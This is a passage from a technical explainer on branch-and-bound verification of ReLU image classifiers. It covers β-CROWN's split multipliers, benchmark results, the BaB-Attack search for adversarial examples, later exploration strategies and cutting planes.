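Suppose back-substitution has reached the pre-activations of some layer, so that $f(x)\ge a^{\top}z+d$ throughout the region. Let $S$ be a diagonal matrix with one entry per neuron in that layer: −1 if a split fixed the neuron as active, +1 if a split fixed it as inactive, and 0 if no split touched it. An active neuron has $z_j\ge0$ and an inactive one has $z_j\le0$, so $S_{jj}z_j\le 0$ everywhere in the region. Now choose a multiplier $\beta_j\ge0$ for each split neuron. The sum $\beta^{\top}Sz$ is never positive in the region, and adding it can only lower the right-hand side:

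$$f(x)\ \ge\ a^{\top}z+d\ \ge\ (a+S\beta)^{\top}z+d .$$

The backward pass then continues as before, with $a+S\beta$ in place of $a$. The new coefficients determine which line the pass uses for each ReLU further back. At the input, the expression is $c^{\top}x+d$, where $c$ and $d$ now depend on the multipliers. Its minimum over the input set is a valid bound for the region.

It may seem odd that adding something negative could help. The reason is that the last step minimises over the entire input set $\mathcal C$, not just the region $R$. At an input on the wrong side of a split, that split's extra term is positive, so it raises the expression at points that used to drag the bound down for no good reason. *Closing the Loop* describes the step as Lagrangian relaxation, the standard technique of replacing a constraint with a weighted penalty. In symbols,

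$$\min_{x\in R} f(x)\ \ge\ \max_{\beta\ge0}\ \min_{x\in\mathcal C}\ \big(c(\beta)^{\top}x+d(\beta)\big).$$

Every non-negative $\beta$ gives a sound bound, and a poor choice only makes the bound looser. This follows from weak duality, which is also why Wong and Kolter could use any feasible solution of their dual problem.

In the example, the neuron is active, so its entry in $S$ is −1 and the bound becomes

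$$f\ \ge\ 0.5+(1-\beta)(x_1+x_2)\ \ge\ 0.5-2\,|1-\beta| .$$

With $\beta=0$ this is the old bound of −1.5. The bound rises to −0.5 at $\beta=0.5$ and to the true minimum, 0.5, at $\beta=1$, then falls back to −1.5 at $\beta=2$. For $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the factor $1-\beta$ does what the slope $\alpha$ did before the split.

The multipliers also make the bound exact on the leaf from the previous section where both neurons are active and $f=0.2+0.5x$. Back-substitution gave a bound of −0.3 there. Multipliers that add up to 0.5 cancel the $x$ term and leave 0.2, which is the minimum of $f$ on that leaf.

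A positive $\beta$ can't raise the bound if the lowest point of the linear bound already satisfies the split. In the main two-neuron example, the half with $x_1+x_2\ge0$ had a bound of −0.5, attained at the corner $x_1=x_2=1$, which lies inside that half. A positive $\beta$ would lower the bound to $-0.5-2\beta$, so the best choice is $\beta=0$, and the search still needs its second split.

The verifier tunes the multipliers $\beta$ by the same gradient steps as the slopes $\alpha$, and sets any negative multiplier to zero. Wang and colleagues took 20 steps per batch with Adam, a standard gradient method, with initial step sizes of 0.1 for the slopes and 0.05 for the multipliers. A region with $k$ splits needs only $k$ multipliers for its output bound. This removes the need for a linear program at each leaf, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out.

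### Ruling out an empty region

Contradictory splits produce a region with no inputs, and Fast-and-Complete needed a solver to detect this. Let $x$ range over $[-1,1]$, and suppose one neuron has pre-activation $x$ and another has $x-0.5$. If a search fixes the first as inactive, which requires $x<0$, and the second as active, which requires $x\ge0.5$, no input satisfies both conditions.

The two splits add $\beta_1x-\beta_2(x-0.5)$ to the bound. If both multipliers equal $\beta$, the $x$ terms cancel:

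$$\beta x-\beta(x-0.5)=0.5\,\beta .$$

So the lower bound rises by $0.5\beta$, whatever $f$ is, and increasing $\beta$ raises it without limit. If the bound was −1 before, any $\beta$ above 2 makes it positive, and the search discards the region by its ordinary rule. This is sound because the region is empty, so any claim about every input in it is true.

The verifier may not get that far in a few gradient steps. Adam seldom moves a variable by much more than the step size, which here starts at 0.05 and shrinks by 2 per cent after each step. Twenty steps from zero would bring $\beta$ to about 0.8 and raise the bound by about 0.4. An empty region whose bound started at −1 would stay on the list, and the search would spend more time on it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete tuning can miss empty regions.

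### The link to linear programming

Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed ranges $l$ and $u$ of the hidden neurons, β-CROWN with the best possible $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gives exactly the minimum of the linear program that has a full triangle for every unstable neuron and every split as a constraint. Without $\beta$, the best slopes $\alpha$ give only the minimum of the program that leaves out the split constraints.

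In a leaf, every ReLU is linear, so there are no slopes left to tune, only $\beta$. The bound is a concave function of $\beta$, so gradient ascent can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. With suitable step lengths, the bound converges to the exact minimum of $f$ in the leaf, or rises past zero if the leaf is empty. Branch and bound with β-CROWN is therefore complete without a linear-programming solver. This matters more in theory than in practice, since most searches finish or time out before they have split every unstable neuron.

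β-CROWN can also beat the linear program, because the hidden ranges need not stay fixed. α-CROWN already tuned them through the slopes in earlier layers, and now the splits can tighten them too. Suppose a later neuron has pre-activation $x_1+x_2+0.5$, which runs from −1.5 to 2.5 over the square. If an earlier split requires $x_1+x_2\ge0$, a multiplier of 1 raises the lower end to 0.5. The later neuron is then provably active, and the search never has to relax it or split it.

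The 2021 experiments did not use this last possibility, because the verifier tuned the hidden ranges only before the first split, when there were no multipliers. Any advantage over linear programs with fixed ranges came from that first round of tuning and from the large number of regions.

### Speed on the CIFAR-10 suite

The main test used the Base, Wide and Deep networks from the previous section, with 100 properties for each network and a one-hour limit per property. β-CROWN ran on one RTX 3090 GPU and one CPU core. The table gives the average time in seconds, with the share of timeouts in brackets.

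| Verifier | How it bounds a region | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet | mixed-integer solver | 2,850 (68%) | 2,418 (46%) | 2,302 (40%) |
| BaBSR | linear programs | 2,368 (36%) | 2,871 (49%) | 2,751 (39%) |
| GNN-online | linear programs | 1,795 (33%) | 1,367 (15%) | 1,055 (4%) |
| Fast-and-Complete | GPU, without $\beta$ | 695 (17%) | 496 (9%) | 106 (1%) |
| A.set | GPU, tighter than triangles | 382 (7%) | 166 (3%) | 190 (2%) |
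| BaDNB | GPU, decomposed linear programs | 309 (7%) | 166 (4%) | 10.5 (0%) |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR's split rule | GPU, with $\beta$ | 226 (6%) | 118 (3%) | 6.1 (0%) |
| β-CROWN, FSB split rule | GPU, with $\beta$ | 118 (3%) | 78 (2%) | 5.7 (0%) |

FSB (filtered smart branching) shortlists neurons with a quick score, then tests the candidate splits with a bound that is quick to compute. De Palma and colleagues introduced it for BaDNB, so BaDNB uses the same split rule as the β-CROWN run in the last row, and β-CROWN was about two to three times as fast. The competing methods' times come from earlier publications and partly reflect different hardware. But hardware can't explain the whole lead on Base, because β-CROWN was faster there than every competing method in the table even on a single CPU core.

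The averages reflect the hardest properties more than typical ones. β-CROWN settled over 90 per cent of the properties within 10 seconds each. If a timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, the three timeouts on Base contribute 108 seconds of the 118-second average, and the two on Wide contribute 72 of the 78. Further extensions eliminated these timeouts, and GCP-CROWN (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) was the first verifier to solve the whole suite.

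### How much of the gain came from β

Wang and colleagues also switched the parts of the method on and off, keeping the FSB rule throughout.

| What the verifier tunes | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | 234 (6%) | 148 (4%) | 5.8 (0%) |
| $\beta$ | 174 (4%) | 103 (2%) | 5.7 (0%) |
| $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | 140 (3%) | 91 (2%) | 5.2 (0%) |
| hidden ranges and $\alpha$ | 164 (4%) | 149 (4%) | 8.6 (0%) |
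| hidden ranges and $\beta$ | 163 (4%) | 89 (2%) | 8.4 (0%) |
| hidden ranges, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | 118 (3%) | 78 (2%) | 5.7 (0%) |

Tuning $\beta$ alone worked better than tuning $\alpha$ alone, and tuning both worked better still. The version without $\beta$ in the fourth row is close in design to Fast-and-Complete, but it took 164 seconds on Base, compared with the 695 published for Fast-and-Complete. Most of the improvement on Base in the first table must therefore come from something other than $\beta$, such as the split rule, better code, separate slopes for more of the bounds, or a faster machine.

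Adding $\beta$ to that version saved another 46 seconds on Base, 36 of which came from a single property that no longer timed out. On Wide, two such properties account for nearly all the saving. The effect on the number of regions is easiest to see on Deep, where no version timed out. There, adding $\beta$ cut the average from 260 to 100 with untuned hidden ranges, and from 66 to 41 with tuned ones.

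### Stopping the search early

Even an unfinished search gives a valid bound, so a verifier can stop after a few minutes, report the properties it has proved and leave the rest undecided. A complete verifier used this way is incomplete, but its results improve with more time, unlike those of a single CROWN bound or a single linear program.

The strongest incomplete methods of the time used better relaxations. One kind, the semidefinite relaxation, also constrains products of neurons' values, so it can be much tighter than bounding each ReLU with lines. SDP-FO, a GPU method that uses this relaxation, took two to three hours per property. Checking 200 images against every wrong class would have taken about 5,400 GPU hours, so Wang and colleagues copied its published results instead of rerunning it.

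They compared it with searches limited to three minutes, on seven networks trained to resist attacks without regard to provable bounds. Here $\varepsilon$ was 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The table shows verified accuracy in per cent, and the limit is again the share of images that survived a PGD attack.

| Network | Tuned slopes, no search | SDP-FO | Search without $\beta$ | Search with $\beta$ | Limit |
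|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 14.0 | 43.4 | 66.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 | 32.8 | 38.5 | 46.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 45.0 | 46.0 | 51.5 | 54.0 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 36.0 | 39.6 | 41.5 | 44.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 42.0 | 40.0 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 25.0 | 39.6 | 33.0 | 41.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 38.5 | 47.8 | 46.0 | 50.5 | 57.5 |

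The search with $\beta$ took 6 to 50 seconds per image on average, while SDP-FO took more than 20 hours. SDP-FO's figures may come from a different sample of images, so the smallest gaps, of two or three points, are weak evidence. But in a direct comparison of bounds on two of the networks, β-CROWN gave a tighter bound than SDP-FO for all 100 images tested, and it ran for three minutes while SDP-FO took 178 minutes on average.

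These results also give a more reliable measure of $\beta$'s contribution, because the searches with and without it ran the same code on the same 200 images. Adding $\beta$ raised verified accuracy by up to 8.5 percentage points, though it made no difference on one network. On the two "Mix" networks, it raised the search's verified accuracy from below SDP-FO's to above it. The search itself often produced a larger gain than adding $\beta$ did. The largest was on MNIST, where searching without $\beta$ raised verified accuracy from 14 to 66 per cent.

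The same experiment is also a check on the theory. Linear programs with full triangles, built on the same tuned hidden ranges, certified exactly the same percentage as the tuned slopes on all seven networks, but took 15 to 360 times as long.

A second comparison used 1,000 images and nine other networks. The strongest competing method was PRIMA, which relaxes groups of neurons together and so avoids the limit that Salman and colleagues found for relaxing one ReLU at a time. β-CROWN is subject to that limit in every region, but it can check a great many regions. On a small MNIST convolutional network, CROWN alone verified 15.8 per cent of the images, PRIMA 59.8 and β-CROWN 72.7, out of a possible 73.2. On the largest CIFAR-10 convolutional network without residual connections, PRIMA verified 48.3 per cent and β-CROWN 51.6, out of a possible 55.0. The two tied only on a residual network, where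 both verified every image that had survived the attack. For the four fully connected networks, β-CROWN also used a mixed-integer solver, which spent up to 80 per cent of the time budget tightening the ranges of hidden neurons.

Wang and colleagues described all these networks as small and said that complete verifiers were still far from the scale of ImageNet. The completeness guarantee also depends on ReLU, because splitting a curved function such as tanh leaves pieces that are still curved.

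### The origin of α,β-CROWN

The team entered its code in the 2021 verification competition under the name α,β-CROWN. Its members included Huan Zhang, who co-wrote the CROWN paper, and Zico Kolter, who co-developed the Wong–Kolter method. The entry used auto_LiRPA to handle the network, α-CROWN to tune the slopes and hidden ranges, and β-CROWN to bound the regions of the search. For small networks, it also used the commercial solver Gurobi to compute the tightest possible hidden ranges for as many neurons as time allowed.

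Twelve teams took part in the competition described in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021). α,β-CROWN scored 779.7 of a possible 800 points under one correction for start-up time and 779.2 under another. VeriNet, which relied on linear programs, came second with 705.0 and 701.2, respectively. α,β-CROWN settled 766 instances and VeriNet settled 717. The award certificate from VNN-COMP (2021) also lists α,β-CROWN's wins in five categories.

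On the very small ACAS Xu networks, α,β-CROWN settled as many instances as the winner but placed sixth because the scoring gave extra points for speed. The OVAL team, which shared third place, also used β-CROWN for most properties and switched to a tighter relaxation for harder ones.

The developers have since moved their code into the α,β-CROWN tool, according to the *β-CROWN* repository. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that the tool still uses these multipliers for its splits, alongside newer components for cutting planes, for clipping and for branching on functions other than ReLU.

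## How BaB-Attack rules out regions to find adversarial examples

When a verifier runs out of time on an image, the image may be robust but too hard to verify, or it may have an adversarial example that no attack has found. Huan Zhang and colleagues built BaB-Attack in 2022 for such images. It splits neurons and bounds regions as β-CROWN does, but it searches for an adversarial example and skips regions where a positive bound shows there can't be one.

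Verified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of images that the network classifies robustly, and the share that survives every known attack is an upper bound. The gap between them consists of undecided images, and it narrows when better proofs raise the lower bound or better attacks reduce the upper one.

### Why gradient attacks miss adversarial examples

PGD starts at a random point in the input set and repeatedly moves every pixel in the direction that lowers $f$. It uses only the slope at the current point, so it can get stuck where every small step raises $f$, even if $f$ is negative elsewhere. It can also land where there is no slope to follow. Let

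$$f(x)=0.5-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.8),\qquad -1\le x\le 1.$$

Below 0.8 the neuron is inactive and $f$ is flat at 0.5, so PGD never moves from a starting point there, even though $f$ falls to −0.1 at $x=1$. With one input, each random start has a one-in-ten chance of landing above 0.8, so a few dozen starts would almost certainly include one that does. But if ten pixels each had to start in the top tenth of their range, only one start in ten billion would succeed.

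This example has only two cases in activation space. With the neuron fixed as active, $f$ equals $2.9-3x$ for $x$ between 0.8 and 1, and a single linear program finds the minimum of −0.1.

Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, had already proposed an attack that optimises directly over a network's linear pieces. They argued that some defences would be less effective against it because it relies on the network's geometry. A mixed-integer solver can search every activation pattern, but it may take hours on a small network. The BaB-Attack team says this is because the solver uses general-purpose methods that ignore the network's structure, can't use the near-misses of quick attacks, and runs mostly on CPUs.

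### Why a verifier's search stays shallow

A GPU verifier already searches activation space quickly, but in an order that suits proofs. To prove a property, it has to raise the lowest bound among the open regions, so it usually splits the region with that bound first. The two halves tend to have higher bounds than their parent, so the search moves to whichever region now has the lowest. The tree grows wide and stays shallow, with few of the network's thousands of neurons fixed in any region.

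Every counterexample lies in some leaf of the tree. A verifier may find one among the inputs it tests during the search, but a search that keeps returning to the top of the tree is unlikely to get near any particular leaf.

### The search from the top

BaB-Attack uses beam search, which keeps a limited number of promising regions at each stage and drops the rest. Before the search starts, it runs PGD from varied starting points and stores the best near-misses in a pool.

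1. Choose $D$ neurons and split the input set on all of them, which gives $2^D$ regions.
2. Compute a lower bound for every region in one GPU batch, using α,β-CROWN.
3. Discard the regions with positive bounds.
4. Sample $K$ of the remaining regions, with a preference for those with very negative bounds.
5. Pass promising regions from this sample to a mixed-integer solver, which looks for a counterexample inside them.
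6. Split each of the $K$ regions on $D$ more neurons, which gives up to $K\cdot2^D$ new regions, and return to step 2.

If region $i$ has lower bound $b_i$, the probability of drawing it is proportional to

$$w_i=\begin{cases}e^{-T b_i} & \text{if } b_i<0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $T=0.1$ by default. At this setting the preference is mild. Lowering a bound by 1 raises the weight by about 11 per cent, and it takes a difference of 10 to multiply the weight by 2.7. If all the bounds lie within a unit or two of each other, the draw is close to uniform.

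In the experiments, $D$ was 8, so each region was split into 256 new ones, and $K$ was as large as GPU memory allowed. Suppose 4,096 regions fit in a batch, so $K=16$. After five rounds, each surviving region would have 40 neurons fixed, and the GPU would have bounded at most 16,640 regions. A full tree has about a trillion regions at that depth. The team also gave each batch 100 tuning steps for the slopes and multipliers, instead of the 20 Wang and colleagues used for verification, because the bounds also had to guide the search.

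Each neuron the search fixes removes a yes-or-no variable from the solver's problem, so the problem gets easier as the search goes deeper. BaB-Attack therefore only has to split until a region is small enough for the solver to handle, not all the way to a leaf.

Unlike step 3, which never discards a counterexample, step 4 can do so because it also drops regions with negative bounds. So if BaB-Attack finds nothing, the image remains undecided. Returning to the dropped regions later would make the search complete, but Zhang and colleagues judged that this would often require too much time and memory to be feasible.

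### Using near-misses

The pool holds up to $M$ inputs for which $f$ is still positive but close to zero, each with a different activation pattern. BaB-Attack uses them in two ways.

The first is diving, a standard trick in integer programming that fixes many variables at once without trying the alternatives. Let $s_{i,m}$ be 1 if neuron $i$ is active for the $m$-th near-miss and 0 if it is inactive. The share of the pool that agrees with the majority is

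$$c(i)=\frac{1}{M}\left|\sum_{m=1}^{M}s_{i,m}-\frac M2\right|+\frac12 .$$

If a neuron is active in nine near-misses out of ten, $c(i)=0.9$. When $c(i)$ reaches a chosen threshold, BaB-Attack fixes the neuron to its majority status in the problems that the top-down search sends to the solver. The assumption is that a real adversarial example will share the settings that the near-misses have in common. The experiments used a threshold of 1, so BaB-Attack fixed only neurons that had the same status in every near-miss in the pool.

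The second use is a bottom-up search, which runs on CPU cores while the GPU runs the top-down search. It starts from the complete pattern of one near-miss, frees the neurons whose states differ across the pool, and keeps the others fixed. The solver then minimises $f$ in this neighbourhood. If the result is still not a counterexample, it can join the pool as a better near-miss. Restarting PGD from the near-misses didn't help, because PGD or a stronger attack had already optimised them.

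The paper gives the threshold for disagreement as 0, which would free every neuron if applied literally. It probably means that the search frees any neuron on which the near-misses differ. In that case, diving and the bottom-up search fix the same neurons, those on which all near-misses in the pool agree, and the top-down problems are smaller only because they add the splits from the beam search. Problem size matters because the team stopped the solver after 30 seconds per problem on MNIST model A, 180 on model B and 360 on the CIFAR-10 models.

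### Results on the hard instances

The team tested eight networks on all 10,000 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They first ran two versions of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 random restarts, and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. They then used the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the images that survived every attack were robust. The hard instances are the images for which it found no proof.

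The table covers the six networks with a substantial number of hard instances. The last two columns give the number of hard instances broken, with the average time per success in brackets.

| Model | Data and $\varepsilon$ | Proved robust | Broken by the first attacks | Hard | Solver alone | BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MNIST, 0.3 | 8,171 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 (66 s) | 20 (36 s) |
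| B | MNIST, 0.3 | 6,746 | 2,271 | 616 | 20 (2,210 s) | 32 (167 s) |
| C | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 4,748 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 (989 s) | 3 (55 s) |
| D | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 4,965 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 (867 s) | 1 (96 s) |
| E | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 4,435 | 2,069 | 914 | 3 (1,852 s) | 6 (108 s) |
| F | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 900 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 9 (938 s) | 26 (66 s) |

BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for 88 of the 3,200 hard instances, and the solver alone found them for 56. On every network except A, BaB-Attack's successful attacks were on average 9 to 18 times as fast as the solver's. These averages exclude timeouts and can cover different images. Both methods had eight CPU cores and an hour per image, but BaB-Attack also had a GPU. However, the team gave the solver the tight pre-activation ranges from α-CROWN, which made it much stronger than in the original work by Tjeng and colleagues.

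Six other attacks did far worse. The best of them, Square, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It found adversarial examples for seven hard instances, and the other five attacks had four successes in total. All six were also much quicker, averaging at most 12 seconds per image, so the comparison doesn't show how they would do with an hour. However, 1,000 PGD runs had already failed on each image.

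These successes hardly change the measured robustness of a network. Before BaB-Attack, the robust accuracy of model B was known to lie between 67.46 and 73.62 per cent, and the 32 new adversarial examples lowered the upper limit to 73.30. For model F, the range was 9.00 to 21.07 per cent, and the upper limit fell to 20.81. BaB-Attack left more than 97 per cent of the hard instances undecided.

The other two networks were trained with provable bounds, using a later version of Wong and Kolter's method. Together they had only one remaining hard instance, so there was almost no gap to close.

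### How many undecided images are robust

Later proofs suggest that many undecided images have no adversarial example to find. On the MNIST network CNN-A-Adv from the previous section, β-CROWN verified 70.5 per cent of the images, and 76.5 per cent survived PGD. *Clip-and-Verify* reports that newer methods verify 76.0 per cent, with the same upper limit of 76.5 per cent. Nearly all the images that β-CROWN left undecided were therefore robust.

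On the CIFAR-10 network CNN-B-Adv, verified accuracy has risen from 46.5 to 51.5 per cent, but the upper limit is still 65.0. Nobody knows whether better proofs or better attacks will resolve the remaining 13.5 per cent of images. The gap is smaller for changes measured by Euclidean distance. Chiu and colleagues report that their branch-and-bound search reaches or nearly reaches the limit set by PGD on most of their main benchmarks.

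### Which parts of BaB-Attack did the work

The team also switched parts of BaB-Attack on and off for the two MNIST networks.

| Version | Model A, broken of 20 | Model B, broken of 616 |
|---|---|---|
| beam search, regions chosen at random | 8 | 4 |
| beam search guided by bounds | 16 | 6 |
| guided, with diving | 16 | 10 |
| guided, with bottom-up search | 20 | 31 |
| guided, with both | 20 | 32 |

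On model A, guidance from the bounds doubled the number of successes. But this test used only 20 of the model's 47 hard instances, and the full attack succeeded on all 20. These are probably the 20 already known to have adversarial examples, which would make the success rates higher than on a fresh set.

On model B, which has far more hard instances, guidance raised the number of successes only from 4 to 6. Both versions involve random choices, so this difference could easily be luck. The bottom-up search added 25 successes, and diving then added one more. So most of the gain on model B came from a CPU solver searching around near-misses rather than from the GPU search.

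The table has no row for the bottom-up search alone, so we can't tell how much the guided search contributes once the bottom-up search is running. The guided search may still help indirectly, since the verifier also runs PGD while bounding regions, which supplies new near-misses for the pool. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of discarding regions that provably contain no adversarial examples from the benefit of preferring regions with very negative bounds. The discarding may matter more, since the preference is mild at $T=0.1$.

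### When a negative bound misleads

A very negative bound may only reflect a loose relaxation. The two-neuron network from earlier sections has a true minimum of 0.5 and a linear lower bound of −0.5. Multiplying its output by ten gives a true minimum of 5 and a bound of −5. If one region of a larger network has these values, and $f$ is linear in a second region with a minimum of −0.1, only the second region contains a counterexample. BaB-Attack would still draw the first with a probability of 62 per cent if it had to choose one of them.

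Each split removes a source of looseness, so a region that still has a negative bound after many splits is more suspicious than one with the same bound near the top. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, built this idea into a verifier called ABONN. For a region with bound $b$ after $k$ splits, in a network of $N$ neurons, they use the score

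$$\lambda\,\frac{k}{N}+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{b}{b_{\min}},$$

where $b_{\min}$ is the most negative bound. ABONN explores high-scoring regions first, with a bonus for parts of the tree that it has rarely visited, in case the score is wrong. Oliva, a successor by Guanqin Zhang and colleagues, keeps the score. One version of it always follows the higher-scoring branch, and the other sometimes chooses at random, less often as the search goes on.

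Both teams found that equal weights ($\lambda=0.5$) worked best and took this as evidence that depth and bound are both useful. The evidence for depth is weak, because after 20 splits in a network of 6,244 neurons, $k/N$ is only 0.003, while $b/b_{\min}$ can be anything up to 1. At equal weights, depth therefore decides only near-ties. Oliva's test of $\lambda$ also covered only 25 problems. In BaB-Attack, depth can't distinguish between regions in a batch, because they have all had the same number of splits.

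The order of exploration can still make a large difference. The table shows how many problems Oliva settled within 1,000 seconds, compared with a baseline that uses the same bounds and rule for choosing neurons but explores regions in the order they were created.

| Network | Problems | In order of creation | Oliva, highest score first | Oliva, partly random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 100 | 96 | 95 | 99 |
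| MNIST, 4 layers | 78 | 65 | 67 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10, Base | 173 | 42 | 154 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10, Deep | 143 | 33 | 92 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide | 196 | 40 | 131 | 112 |

Oliva was faster mainly on problems that have a counterexample. When the property was true, it took about as long as the baseline, because a proof has to cover every region whatever the order. Fukuda and colleagues found the same for ABONN on MNIST, but ABONN also sped up some proofs on one CIFAR-10 network. They suspect that its order happened to lead to better choices of neurons to split.

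Both tools also settled far more of the CIFAR-10 problems than α,β-CROWN. But the teams ran every tool on an eight-core CPU machine, so α,β-CROWN could not use the large GPU batches it was designed for. Neither study included BaB-Attack.

β-CROWN already tests the point where the linear lower bound is smallest. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses it to decide which neuron to split when the point turns out to be a false alarm. PGD is less suitable for this purpose, since it may return no violation at all.

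### Later searches for counterexamples

BaB-Attack is now part of the α,β-CROWN tool, according to Zhang and colleagues' conference slides. It takes minutes, while a gradient attack takes seconds, and it needs access to all the network's weights. The team therefore recommends it for images on which faster attacks have found no adversarial example, and for networks small enough for a verifier to handle.

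More recent work looks for good candidates without a mixed-integer solver. *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks* (Tong, Cai and Serra, 2024) combines linear relaxations of the whole network with linear programs over individual linear pieces. The method is meant to optimise a network's output in general, and its advantage over a leading mixed-integer solver grew with the number of inputs, layers and neurons.

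Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, replace the yes-or-no variables with continuous ones. For each unstable neuron with pre-activation $z$ and output $\hat z$, they require

$$z=p-q,\qquad \hat z=p,\qquad p\ge0,\quad q\ge0,\quad pq=0.$$

If $z=3$, the only solution is $p=3$ and $q=0$, so the neuron outputs 3. If $z=-2$, the only solution is $p=0$ and $q=2$, so the neuron outputs 0. The constraints therefore describe ReLU exactly. A solver for smooth nonlinear problems can handle them, though it may stop at a local minimum. In practice, the solver allows $pq$ to be slightly above zero, which changes the result by less than 0.00001.

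Any exact solution corresponds to a real input and the network's output on it, so if $f$ is negative, that input is a counterexample. E-Globe runs this solver inside a branch-and-bound search that uses β-CROWN for lower bounds. Only a few constraints change after a split, so the solver starts from the parent region's solution. E-Globe also uses the activation pattern of the best solution to choose which neurons to split next, much as BaB-Attack uses the patterns of its near-misses. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this solver found markedly lower values of $f$ than PGD did over a wide range of $\varepsilon$.

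Exact solvers are still useful for small remaining problems. *FocusBranch* (2026) considers attacks that can change a few pixels by any amount. For some images, it proves that no change to a given number of pixels can fool the network, and its mixed-integer fallback then finds an adversarial example that changes one more pixel. Together, these results establish the minimum number of pixels an attack must change for those images.

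## How cutting planes and clipping reduce the number of regions

A branch-and-bound search needs many regions because the bound on each one is loose. Tuning the slopes tightens the bounds only up to a limit, which Salman and colleagues call the convex relaxation barrier. Most progress since β-CROWN has come from reducing the number of regions needed, through better splits, constraints that link several neurons, and linear bounds that earlier verifiers computed but discarded. All of these methods add time per region, so a search with fewer regions isn't always faster.

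### The convex relaxation barrier

The barrier applies to any method that relaxes each ReLU separately and uses only the range of its pre-activation. No such method can give tighter bounds than a linear program that uses the full triangle relaxation for every unstable neuron, even if further linear programs first find the tightest range for every hidden neuron. Salman and colleagues solved all these programs exactly on a cluster of 1,000 machines, which took more than 22 years of processor time.

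The table gives three of their MNIST results, for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The PGD column is a lower bound on the true error under attack, and each column to its right is an upper bound.

| Training | $\varepsilon$ | Error under PGD | Limit, exact solver | Limit, best triangles | Limit, Wong–Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
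| ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| with the Wong–Kolter bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the first network, the best triangle relaxation closed only about 10 points of a 55-point gap. Missed attacks can't explain all of the remaining gap, because a mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit proved a further 27 per cent of the images robust. The barrier hardly matters for the third network, whose training had already made the relaxation tight.

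One way past the barrier is to relax a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does this, and its fast propagation method outperformed the best possible triangle-based verifier. The main two-neuron example shows why this can work. Since $x_1\le1$, the first neuron's pre-activation $x_1+x_2$ is at most $1+x_2$, which is never negative, so the neuron's output is at most $1+x_2$ too. In the same way, the second neuron outputs at most $1-x_2$. Therefore

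$$f\ \ge\ 2.5-(1+x_2)-(1-x_2)\ =\ 0.5,$$

which is the true minimum, with no split at all. The triangle's upper line for the first neuron is the average of $1+x_1$ and $1+x_2$, and averaging them loses the cancellation. The drawback is that a neuron with many inputs has exponentially many inequalities of this type, so a verifier has to pick out a useful few.

### Choosing which neuron to split

A good split raises the bound in both halves. BaBSR, the rule that Bunel and colleagues devised, estimates the gain for every unstable neuron from a single backward pass. In back-substitution, a neuron with a negative coefficient $c_j$ takes the upper line, whose constant term lowers the bound by

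$$\frac{-l_ju_j}{u_j-l_j}\,\max(0,-c_j).$$

Splitting the neuron makes that line unnecessary, so this loss disappears in both halves. *Clip-and-Verify* calls this loss the intercept score. The full BaBSR score also uses the neuron's bias to estimate the effect of the change in slope.

In the main example, both neurons have $c=-1$, $l=-2$ and $u=2$, so each scores 1. Splitting on the first neuron raised the constant in the linear bound by 1 in both halves, but steeper slopes cancelled the gain in the active half.

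Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), from De Palma and colleagues, guards against such errors by testing splits before choosing one. It shortlists the neurons with the best scores in each layer, computes a quick bound for both halves of each candidate split, and picks the candidate whose worse half has the highest bound. With ten candidates, this adds twenty quick bounds per region. Even with these extra bounds, FSB took about half as long as BaBSR on Base and a third less time on Wide in Wang and colleagues' tests of β-CROWN.

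### Constraints that link neurons

A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that removes part of a relaxation without removing any solution that matters. Mixed-integer solvers have long used cuts. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which brings them into back-substitution. A cut can involve the pre-activations $z$, the outputs $\hat z$ and the yes-or-no variables $s$ of any neurons in the network:

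$$\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}\left(H^{(i)}z^{(i)}+G^{(i)}\hat z^{(i)}+Q^{(i)}s^{(i)}\right)\le d .$$

The relaxation lets each $s$ take any value from 0 to 1. The verifier uses gradient steps to tune a multiplier for each cut along with the slopes, just as β-CROWN tunes a multiplier for each split.

Suppose a search on the main example has already ruled out the region where both neurons are active. Any counterexample must then have at least one inactive neuron, so $s_1+s_2\le1$. From the exact formulation, $\hat z\le us=2s$ for each neuron, which gives $f\ge2.5-2s_1-2s_2$. Adding the cut with a multiplier of 2 gives

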